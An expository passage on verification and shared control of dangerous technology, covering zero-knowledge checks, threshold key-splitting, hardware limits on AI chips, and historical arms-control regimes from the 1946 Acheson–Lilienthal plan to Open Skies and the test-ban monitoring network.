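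The checks described so far rely on measurements and calculations, but many important questions require an outside source. Whether an employee is fit to work at heights depends on a doctor's opinion, and whether a molecule is toxic depends on a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, call such a source an *oracle*. They proved that it is not always possible to check a claim that depends on an oracle without learning the confidential data behind it.

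Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes a long series of tests. Only a laboratory can run the tests, and anyone who wants a result must tell it the molecule's structure. In the mathematical version, there are 2ᵐ possible molecules and m tests, and each result is an independent coin toss. A given molecule passes every test with probability 1/2ᵐ. For large m, there is about a 37 per cent chance that no molecule passes them all.

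In that case, a dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and send exactly the messages that an honest company would send. The customer can't tell the difference without asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any check that reliably catches liars will also, at least some of the time, reveal an honest company's secret.

The result holds even if the customer can spend much longer on the check than the company spent on the original work. It also holds for *debate*, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge find the truth. But the result rules out only a method that works for every check of this kind. Particular checks may have features that make privacy possible, and zero-knowledge proofs can still handle an audit that is an ordinary calculation on hidden data, such as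 counting operations.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which is to have the oracle sign its answers. The laboratory would test the molecule and digitally sign each result. The company could then prove in zero knowledge that it holds results signed by the laboratory that support its claim, without showing the customer the molecule. This needs only a standard cryptographic assumption. However, the laboratory sees the structure, and everyone has to trust it to keep the structure secret and sign only honest results. This is the recursive oversight problem again, although trusting one laboratory with one molecule may be much easier than trusting a global inspectorate with everything.

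Monitoring dangerous technology often calls for judgement of this sort. The INF Treaty's missile sensor only had to measure neutrons, but, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Negotiators may have to base a rule on something they can measure, such as the size of a training run, and hope that it corresponds to the danger. Baker and colleagues note that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose.

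Limits on research are even harder to express in a form that a machine can check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace, so it considers methods such as whistleblowing and monitoring scientific publications. These methods require a person to read the publication or hear the whistleblower and decide whether the research was forbidden.

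### Suspicion about people

Bostrom hoped that structured transparency might reduce the danger of a surveillance system kept in reserve. It could also be applied to the High-tech Panopticon. Secure enclaves could process the video from everyone's tags, and an officer would receive a clip only when the software found something suspicious. Officers could no longer look up a former girlfriend or watch how a politician spends the evening. People would have real privacy for most of the time they are under observation.

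But no template exists for a person who is about to build a bomb from household materials. The software would have to flag people based on ordinary behaviour, so even if the encryption never failed, false alarms would send officers clips of a great many innocent people. To clear someone, an officer would need to know, for example, why she was buying batteries or whom she was meeting. Each answer would reveal more about her life, and often about someone else's.

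Even perfect input privacy would also do little for the engineer who wanted to restore elections, because it limits what the operator sees without restricting what the operator may ask. Suppose the government asks the system to list everyone organizing an unauthorized political meeting. The system could keep all conversations hidden, reveal nothing about anybody else and still return her name, which is all the police need to arrest her.

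Trask and colleagues ask only how to enforce a flow of information that people have already chosen, and deliberately leave aside what an ideal one would be. They also warn that some privacy tools can reduce accountability. SecureDNA's locked database is a small example, because a DNA company can't read the list of hazards and so can't check for itself that every entry is dangerous.

The same monitoring equipment can often be used to check many different things. The platform in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* could serve many verification goals, because it would collect enough evidence to identify each job that a cluster runs. This flexibility is useful to negotiators who don't yet know what a future treaty will forbid, but it would be just as useful to a government that wanted to find out who was using AI to write leaflets. A great deal therefore depends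 on who may change what the platform is used to check.

It helps if the question a monitor answers can be public. Two states can publish a limit on training runs, or the entire procedure for comparing warheads, without helping a cheater much. Everyone can then see what the monitor is checking, even though nobody sees the data. A system that looks for bomb-makers in the general population has to keep its criteria secret, so the people it watches could not find out what it is looking for.

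## Dividing the authority to search, to act and to change the rules

Hiding data doesn't protect the engineer as long as the government alone decides what to ask. If the system needed the permission of several independent stakeholders, as Bostrom suggests, one body would still own the sensors but could not use them alone. Designers could require this permission to search the data, to act on what a search finds, and to change the rules. The power to change the rules probably matters most, because a government that can add political meetings to the list of forbidden activities will get its searches and arrests approved by anyone who only checks requests against the list.

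### Splitting a key among five people

Threshold authorization requires at least k of n independent parties to consent to an action. Cryptography can enforce this rule. Suppose the High-tech Panopticon encrypted all its recordings, so that searching them required a secret key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split such a key so that any three of five people can recover it, while any two learn nothing about it.

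Take the number 42 as the key. Whoever sets up the system hides it in a curve, f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x², where 7 and 3 are random numbers. All the arithmetic wraps round at 97, as a clock wraps round at 12, so 118 becomes 21. The five holders receive the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. Three points fix a curve of this kind, and the first three holders can compute the key as 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. The first two alone are stuck. For each of the 97 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through both of their points, so their shares give them no reason to prefer one key to another. (A real key has dozens of digits.)

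In this simple version, whoever chose the curve knows the key, and so does anyone who watched three holders reassemble it. Later methods avoid both problems by having the holders create the key jointly and each use a share to do part of the decryption, much as SecureDNA's key servers do. The whole key therefore never exists in one place, and the holders must consent to each search.

### How many signatures to require

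Suppose each of the five holders has a 10 per cent chance of capture, meaning that someone who wants to abuse the system can get that holder's consent. Each also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified request, perhaps because of doubt, absence or a political quarrel. If the holders behave independently, the chance that an abuser can get three signatures is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9 per cent.

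The same method gives the other figures.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abuser gets them | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring all five signatures makes abuse very unlikely but blocks two out of three justified requests. Requiring three of the five looks like a sensible compromise, though not for every kind of decision. If the holders had to approve each intervention against 8,000 would-be attackers, this rule's failure rate of about 6 per cent would let about 460 of them go ahead. To stay within the limit of one attacker, each holder would have to refuse fewer than about 2.3 per cent of justified requests, and every other part of the system would have to work perfectly. The holders would also have to sort through millions of false alarms.

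Threshold authorization therefore suits rare, important decisions, such as adding an activity to the list the software looks for or switching on a turnkey system. These decisions can more easily wait a few days, and a single bad one could affect everyone.

The low figures for abuse depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose each still has a 10 per cent chance of capture, but an event with a probability of 1 per cent would capture all five at once. One government might gain the power to appoint them all, or an intruder might find a flaw in software they all use. The chance of abuse is then at least 1 per cent whatever the threshold. With a five-of-five threshold, that is a thousand times the figure for independent failures. Adding holders who are exposed to the same event would not reduce it, and if shared causes account for the whole risk, five holders are no safer than one.

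Fear could lead five honest people to sign whatever the government asked the day after an attack destroyed a city. A shared interest can have the same effect less visibly, as when Europol approved every American request for SWIFT data and received leads in return. Choosing holders who want different things, such as a court, an opposition party and a foreign government, could reduce this risk, but people who distrust one another also refuse more often. If each holder turned down 40 per cent of justified requests instead of 20, a rule requiring three of five approvals would block about 32 per cent of them.

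A key also controls only the systems that require it. Encryption can stop an official from reading recordings, but police can use their guns without a key-holder's approval. A government that commands the police could arrest the key-holders, threaten their families or install new cameras that don't use the key. Putting some key-holders abroad would help, but threshold authorization is still likely to restrain searches and software much better than it restrains force.

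### Citizens, international bodies and approvers

In Bostrom's variation on the Panopticon, which he offers as an illustration and not a finished design, at least 10 of 100 random citizens must vote to investigate before the authorities learn who is in a clip. Nobody could bribe or threaten the panel in advance, because nobody knows who will be on it. But the threshold is low. If each citizen independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a clip suspicious, about 3 per cent of panels reach 10 votes. At 10 per cent, 55 per cent of panels do, and at 20 per cent, 99.8 per cent do. So if one citizen in five disapproves of the engineer's meeting, the authorities will almost certainly find out who attended. The panel is therefore a poor defence for an unpopular minority, although it is a good one against an official with a private grudge.

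Raising the trigger to 50 votes would protect her, but it would protect many plotters too. Even with the trigger at 10, a plot that one citizen in five can recognize escapes about 0.2 per cent of the time, so 19 attackers out of 8,000 would get through. If the software flagged 0.1 per cent of the world's population each day, every person on Earth would have to review a clip about every ten days. Someone would also have to run the lottery that picks the panels.

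In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes controlling machines instead of people. Industrial-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies all signed once a week, and their signatures would be valid for every device or for none. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. He would adopt this plan only if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak.

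That last feature is the most original part of the proposal. A prosecutor who can choose among thousands of lawbreakers can persecute a dissident, and a government that can cut off one country's banks can coerce that country. Buterin's signatories would have no such choice, because they could not shut down an enemy's data centre without shutting down their friends' too. But any one of them could threaten to shut down everything. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body failed to sign only once in 1,000 weeks, the chance of an unintended shutdown within a year would be about 14 per cent. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would not prevent a signatory from using the threat of a deliberate one as blackmail.

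Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips that would follow more detailed rules. Each chip would have a built-in guarantee processor, which could, for example, block a training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The rules would need updating as AI changed. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a set of rules could expire after a fixed period, and the chip would then stop working or fall back on a more restrictive baseline.

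In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states or blocs act as *approvers*, and the rules change only if all of them sign an update. Each update lasts perhaps three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new one, a majority can extend the old one. A single approver can therefore block a change but cannot switch off the world's chips by refusing to sign.

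Requiring unanimity makes it hard to introduce rules that serve one side's politics, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. The alternative is a vote, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other states could agree on a rule that slows the type of chip one state mainly uses, or press that state to share its technology.

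Allowing a majority of approvers to extend a set of rules creates an opportunity to cheat. For example, after all three approvers sign a stricter set, two of them could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists. Chips could report which version they are running, but their owner could claim that some chips went missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and blocks any that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

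They worry more that a state could find a way around the rules on its own chips and then veto every change to those rules, leaving only its rivals bound by them. They write that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

For licences that let individual chips operate, they reverse the threshold. A signature from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to refuse before someone's chips were disabled. With five such states and the earlier probabilities, an abuser would have a 0.001 per cent chance of getting all five to refuse. However, a genuine violator could keep its chips running with the support of just one of the five.

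A small engineering decision can also create or remove an outside authority. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two ways for the chips in a cluster to learn which other chips they may exchange data with. They can look up the addresses in a local table or ask an external governance system for permission. Both methods let the cluster work, but the second gives an outside party a say over every cluster that forms.

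The three proposals differ most in what happens when the key-holders do nothing.

| | Citizen panel | Weekly signatures | Rule updates in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | 10 of 100 random citizens | All three international bodies | All approvers for a change, a majority for an extension |
| What they consent to | Identifying someone in a clip | Another week of large-scale AI computing | What AI chips may compute |
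| If they don't | The person stays anonymous | All the hardware stops | The chips stop or fall back on a baseline |
| Likeliest abuse | Exposing an unpopular minority | Blackmail by one body | Escaping the rules, then vetoing changes to them |

The baseline can work as a bill of rights. Aarne and Petrie would let a sufficiently small cluster run anything, whatever the approvers decided later, so nobody could censor small models everywhere. They also consider a *ratchet*, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. That would protect users against a future tyranny, but it would stop the approvers from responding to unforeseen dangers. A permanent ban on rules that single out one state would be more useful, but nobody knows how to write one precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

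### The plans of 1946

All these designs leave open who should be in control. Governments argued about that question in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In January, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose how the world should control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the US position. Its consultants did most of the work. They were led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The government published their report in March.

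The consultants considered and rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. They concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). Their reasons were political as well as technical. If nations owned enrichment plants and reactors, they would compete to build them, and inspectors would have to judge whether each plant was serving a peaceful purpose, which the consultants expected to cause endless disputes.

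The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed international ownership, under which an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Nations and companies could carry out safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors. Because no nation could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one would prove a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out its purpose.

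The consultants accepted that a government could seize the authority's plants on its territory. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries to preserve a strategic balance, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those within its borders. A seizure would be obvious, the country responsible would still need time to make bombs, and other countries could respond by using plants of their own.

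President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. In his address to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain penalties for violators. No country could escape them by using its veto in the Security Council, where the UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members block such action, even against itself. Acheson thought the addition was a mistake. If a great power decided to build bombs, he argued, the others would have to choose between war and acceptance whatever the voting rules were, so the clause would achieve little and would give the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

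Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs and secrets in stages, after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and banning atomic weapons first. Governments would destroy existing weapons within three months and then work out controls.

The Soviets objected that the American plan would open their country to foreign surveys and put their uranium under outside control while the Americans still had the bomb. They also objected that the authority would own and manage an important industry inside a planned economy, and that its decisions would depend on a majority of countries that usually voted with Washington. The Americans answered that under a ban without controls, they would be giving up their bombs in exchange for only a promise.

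On 30 December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviets could veto it, and the talks eventually failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It had been working on one throughout the negotiations, so it probably would not have agreed to a different text either.

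The dispute over the veto was about how many members had to agree before a violator could be punished. Baruch wanted to lower that threshold so that one refusal could not protect a violator. The Soviets doubted that the other members were independent, and the vote suggests that they had some reason to. Dividing authority among twelve members gives little protection to a country that expects ten of them to vote together.

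### Ownership as a substitute for intrusive inspection

Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly on advanced AI deserves another look. If states kept their own large computing clusters and promised to limit how they used them, monitors would have to find out whether a permitted machine was running a forbidden program. If a single international body did all the most advanced work, monitors would only have to check that nobody else had enough chips to compete with it, and could mostly ignore what ran on those chips.

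This would require monitors only to find clusters, which is easier than learning what the clusters compute. A monitor that never examines anyone's programs also gathers much less collateral information. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that economies of scale might make some enforcement unnecessary. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, for instance, they might get so far ahead that even another great power could not catch up.

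A monopoly on the most advanced AI systems would not reduce inspections if weaker systems were also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that some form of global verification would still be necessary if modest AI can help small groups make powerful biological weapons. A monopoly would also require states to give up clusters they already own. Only a few countries had made much progress with nuclear technology in 1946, whereas large data centres now serve ordinary businesses in many countries.

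A monopoly also gives its operator much more power. The organization might seize power for itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope that it would lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency would have no way to deliver a warhead. The comparison seems weaker for AI, because a capable system could attack a distant country's computers over an ordinary network connection, without needing anything like a missile.

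Spreading the facilities around would also fail to give the protection that the consultants of 1946 expected. A government that seized a uranium plant would need time to turn its output into bombs, but one that seized a data centre might copy the model inside within hours and run it elsewhere. Restoring the delay would require that no single site hold a complete and usable copy of the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see promise in a technical lock that would let a large training run start only if every major power turned its own key. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's network than to their own. Requiring every key would make secret advances by one party less likely, but it would also let any one power veto everyone's research. Each power would also need to examine the lock closely before trusting it, and what it learned could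 help it interfere with the lock.

They claim only that it is too early to rule out a monopoly, not that it is the best choice. The one serious attempt to create one failed, but they also find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They consider a regime modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible option, because it lets the leading states keep the technology.

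### Two governments at the top

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave AI chips with their owners and divide the work of governing them. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the decisions. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might join the council later. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, and the US and Chinese governments would also carry out their own checks. As many other countries as possible would join the agreement without joining the council.

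Scher and colleagues deliberately restrict the number of parties needed to amend the agreement. They have a strong practical reason to do so, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A limit on computation that is safe when governments sign the agreement may therefore soon be too high. If nearly 200 governments had to approve each change, the rules might never catch up.

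If two members must agree, the earlier probabilities give a 1 per cent chance that an abuser controls both and a 36 per cent chance that a justified change fails. For other countries, though, the main danger is that the two governments could agree freely. The United States and China are rivals, but both might benefit from keeping everyone else's AI weak. The agreement would give them respectable grounds for doing so, and they could enforce it through export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of other countries' projects. Scher and colleagues correctly say that the arrangement reflects geopolitical reality, but that might not reassure a country with no vote.

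One compromise would be to require more approval for some amendments than for others. The two governments could lower a computing limit quickly by themselves, because a limit that applies equally to everyone is hard to aim at a particular country. They would need a much larger majority to restrict a new field of research or monitor a new kind of activity. This would keep most of the speed of letting the two governments act alone, and make it harder to turn an agreement about superintelligence into an agreement about something else.

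### Who is able to answer back

In 2026, a team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements to study how monitoring agreements usually distribute power. The team coded each agreement for *access* (how far a party may look into another's activities), *recourse* (how far it can dispute what inspectors conclude) and *burden* (how much reporting and other work it must do). Strong verification was uncommon, and states had far more often agreed to consult each other and make declarations. Where access was greater, burden was usually greater too, but recourse did not increase to the same extent. Agreements between two parties tended to have more inspection and heavier duties, while those among many parties had more consultation and weaker inspection.

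This is a hackathon study, so people with more time need to check the pattern. It may also have an innocent explanation. Two rivals that inspect each other have less use for a formal appeal, because either can retaliate by restricting the other's inspectors. Recourse matters most to states that are inspected but don't inspect anyone, and the team recognized that counting a treaty's provisions can't show which states they affect.

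The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but no inspector checks whether they do. They voluntarily let the agency inspect some of their civilian plants.

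The inequality extends to changing and enforcing the rules. An amendment needs approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear powers. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but the same five states can use their vetoes there to shield an ally. An ordinary member therefore can't alter its duties and depends on other governments to enforce them fairly.

India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. It tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it anyway. A member of the hackathon team concluded that such unequal arrangements don't last, because they lead excluded states to acquire the forbidden capability. India's case supports this, but the treaty as a whole is evidence against it. The treaty has lasted for more than half a century and has about 190 members,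 and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. States without nuclear weapons gain important, if partial, assurance that their neighbours won't build any. Emery-Xu and colleagues also stress that the great powers worked hard to uphold the treaty, offering security guarantees to states that complied and threatening those that didn't.

An unequal agreement can evidently be stable. That is little comfort to anyone worried about lock-in, since stability is part of what they fear.

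### Appeal and expiry

An appeal is useful only if someone independent hears it before the damage becomes irreversible. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sets a very short deadline for this. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" on another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. Nobody demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has never been tested in a real dispute.

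Appeals by individuals would be much harder to organize than appeals by states. If the Panopticon flagged 8 million innocent people and one in 100 appealed, the courts would have 80,000 cases. They would also have to judge suspicions based on secret criteria. British courts deal with secret evidence by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who may see the evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. This is better than no challenge at all, but an advocate will find it difficult to dispute a suspicion without asking the suspect for an explanation.

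An expiry date forces those who want to keep an authority to gather consent again. How well this works depends on how many holders must agree to renew it. Suppose an authority expires every three months and renewal takes three of five holders, each of whom refuses a justified renewal 20 per cent of the time. Over ten years, a justified authority would have a 91 per cent chance of lapsing at least once. If any single holder could renew it, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. But one captured holder could then keep renewing a bad authority indefinitely, and if each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five is.

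The more society depends on a monitor, the less credible the threat to let its powers expire. If AI training rules lapsed, expensive chips might sit idle for a few weeks, but cities could be destroyed if the lapse removed the only protection against homemade nuclear bombs.

Members can also vote to remove an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Those without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the chance to refuse a later renewal if disarmament went too slowly.

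### The right to leave

If other members capture a monitoring body, a state's last peaceful protection is to leave. A violator about to be caught would also want to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Under such a rule, a state can use its membership to acquire reactors and expertise, then leave and build a bomb.

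Abolishing the right to leave would be worse in one respect, because it would make the global body the single point of failure that Bostrom warns about. It would also discourage states from joining. A more promising approach is to make leaving slow and visible. Suppose it takes 18 months to build a forbidden weapon, and a leaving state must give 24 months' notice and admit inspectors until the end. It could still leave, but it would gain no secret head start, and other states would have two years to negotiate, rearm or impose sanctions. The consultants of 1946 relied on the same principle when they assumed that a government might seize the plants on its soil and tried to ensure that everyone would have warning.

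Rules built into chips would also slow a state's departure from an agreement. A state able to make its own chips could leave by producing unrestricted ones, but Aarne and Petrie note that the others would have time to react. Yet they suspect that an agreement without built-in rules, in which states only verify one another's behaviour, would often be more stable. If one side left, the other could follow immediately, so leaving first would bring little advantage. With locked chips, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own could build a long lead before its rivals unlocked theirs.

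Aarne and Petrie support this with a simple model of a race between two blocs. Suppose that staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. If the side that leaves first wins 75 per cent of the time when no catastrophe occurs, leaving is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c), where c is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. Leaving is better than staying only if c is below about 11 per cent, close to their own result of around 10 per cent. The result depends on what governments believe. A leader who thought the danger was 2 per cent, or valued victory at three times the current balance of power, would leave.

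A notice period before a country leaves the system works only when the danger takes time to prepare, as it does with enrichment plants and large clusters of AI chips. If anyone could make a bomb from household materials in an afternoon, no notice period would be long enough, because people in the departing country could start building bombs as soon as monitoring ended. The other states would have to accept that risk or force the country to stay, and whoever could force it to stay would hold the decisive power that the signatures were meant to divide.

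## Monitoring by many parties instead of one

Signatures and vetoes divide control over a single monitoring system, but anyone who captures enough of the signatories controls all of it. Another approach is for several parties to monitor one another without a central operator, each keeping its own judgement and means of responding. States already do this in three ways.

| | Who collects | Who sees the results | Who decides what they mean |
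|---|---|---|---|
| National satellites and sensors | Each state that has them | That state, and anyone it chooses to tell | That state |
| Open Skies Treaty | Members, by flying over one another | Both states involved, and any member that asks for a copy | Each member, because the joint commission needs consensus |
| International Monitoring System | Local institutions in 89 countries | Every state that has signed the test-ban treaty | Each state |

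### National satellites

The SALT I agreements relied on satellites instead of inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Each government trusted its pictures because it had taken them itself, and with two separate systems, nobody could control all the monitoring by taking over one.

When the United States and the Soviet Union operated nearly all reconnaissance satellites, other countries had to take a superpower's word for what the satellites showed. In 1978, France proposed an international agency that would operate satellites on behalf of all countries, but neither superpower supported the idea and the agency was never created. Other governments can now buy some satellite images commercially, but a government that discovers a violation by itself still has to persuade others or act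 alone.

### Open Skies

In 1955, President Eisenhower suggested that the superpowers open their airspace to each other's cameras. The Soviet Union dismissed this as espionage. After the Cold War, countries from NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. The treaty lets members fly unarmed aircraft over all of one another's territory.

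Much of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits what observers can learn. Each member may fly over another as often as the other may fly over it. Every member must be able to buy the same sensors, and the cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. The aircraft may not carry equipment for recording radio signals, the kind that American sources said was hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations. Monitors from the observed country are on board, and both sides are present when the crew seals the film. The observed country gets a copy of the film, and any other member can ask for one.

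These rules remove one of the main fears about inspection. The observed state knows exactly what the flight recorded, because it has the same pictures.

Members had equal rights but didn't use them equally. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) reports that the United States flew nearly three times as many flights over Russia as Russia flew over the United States. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, only eight members had certified aircraft equipped with sensors by the end of 2021. Smaller states still benefited. In 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights, which helped monitor the area along its border with Russia.

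The treaty had no good way to deal with a member that broke the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2016) cites the US State Department's complaint that Russia refused flights over Chechnya and limited them over Moscow and near Georgia. The joint commission could discuss this, but any member, including Russia, could block a decision. In 2018, a dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented agreement on quotas, and the regular flights stopped for the year.

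The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and blamed Russian violations. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass pictures of its territory to the United States. President Putin said that NATO countries would "make everything available to our US partners". Sixteen European states rejected the demand, and Russia left in December 2021. Graef notes that almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and that NATO members don't fly over one another. The treaty therefore lost much of its purpose, although flights continue. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported plans for a Romanian aircraft to fly over Bosnia and Herzegovina in September 2026.

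Moscow saw the NATO members of the Open Skies Treaty as a single recipient of imagery with several aircraft, much as it had seen the UN's atomic energy commission as a single bloc in 1946. The United States and Russia, the two countries that left the treaty, also lost the least because both had excellent satellites.

### A network that leaves judgement to states

The International Monitoring System has lasted better, partly because its stations reveal so little about their host countries. It is meant to detect violations of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, coordinates it. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about 90 per cent of them already work.

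Of the stations, 170 measure shock waves in the ground, 11 detect the sound of explosions in the ocean, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 detect radioactive particles or gases. Local institutions run the stations under contract. Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and its equipment has tamper detectors, so a host can't easily falsify what its station sends. Analysts in Vienna process the data and share them with every state that has signed the treaty. The analysts describe what the instruments recorded, but each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

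The CTBTO has very little power to abuse. Vibrations in the ground reveal almost nothing about a country's army or politics. Its monitoring network also doesn't depend entirely on the country it monitors, because a large explosion shakes the ground far beyond the border. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests without having a station there.

In February 2026, an American official accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that it had found nothing that looked like a test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not establish their cause from these data alone.

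Other people could examine the accusation too. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places both events well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site itself that day. However, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

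China denied the charge. VCDNP (2026) explains that the CTBTO can't pursue the matter without on-site inspections. These will be available only when the treaty enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Even with the treaty in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council would have to approve an inspection.

The accusation therefore remains unresolved. Outsiders had enough evidence to doubt it but not to disprove it. Governments can tolerate this uncertainty because one very small test, if it happened, posed no immediate threat, but they could not wait years to find out whether someone had released a pathogen.

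### Citizens who watch officials

*The Transparent Society* (1998), by the physicist and novelist David Brin, applies mutual monitoring to governments and their citizens. Brin compares two cities with cameras on every street. In the first, the pictures go to the police. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters and in the room where officers watch the screens. Many other indoor places in the second city have no cameras.

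Brin expects cameras to spread regardless of the law. He thinks privacy laws would mostly restrain ordinary people, while the powerful would keep watching in secret. He would therefore let citizens watch officials as closely as officials watch them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't give people equal power to use it. A police officer who learns your name can look you up and detain you, whereas you can do little with his name except complain. Open Skies had the same weakness, because Estonia and the United States had the same right to pictures of Russia, but only the United States could do much about what they showed.

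The best reply is that a citizen doesn't need power over an officer if she can give her evidence to somebody who does have it. In May 2020, a 17-year-old filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police at first described the death as a medical incident, but her video contradicted them, and a jury convicted the officer of murder the following year. She had no power over him, but prosecutors and jurors did, and they didn't answer to his department.

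The engineer's country has no independent institutions left. She could watch a minister order her arrest on a live broadcast, and the police would still come. Openness might still help her by showing how many people wanted elections, which citizens of a dictatorship usually can't find out. The police would see this too, but they might not be able to arrest everyone. Mutual transparency seems better at keeping independent institutions honest than at replacing them once they are gone.

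Letting everyone see every camera could also worsen the danger that would justify a Panopticon. A bomb-maker could find out where the officers were. Worse, anybody could watch a bomb-maker's hands and learn the method. A censor could remove those recordings, but the public would then have to trust the censor.

### Citizens who report violations

An older proposal relies on what people already know. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), edited by Seymour Melman of Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people", in which citizens would tell an international authority about secret weapons work in their own country. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, revived the idea in the 1990s as "societal verification". He wanted every state to make such reporting a legal right and duty of its citizens.

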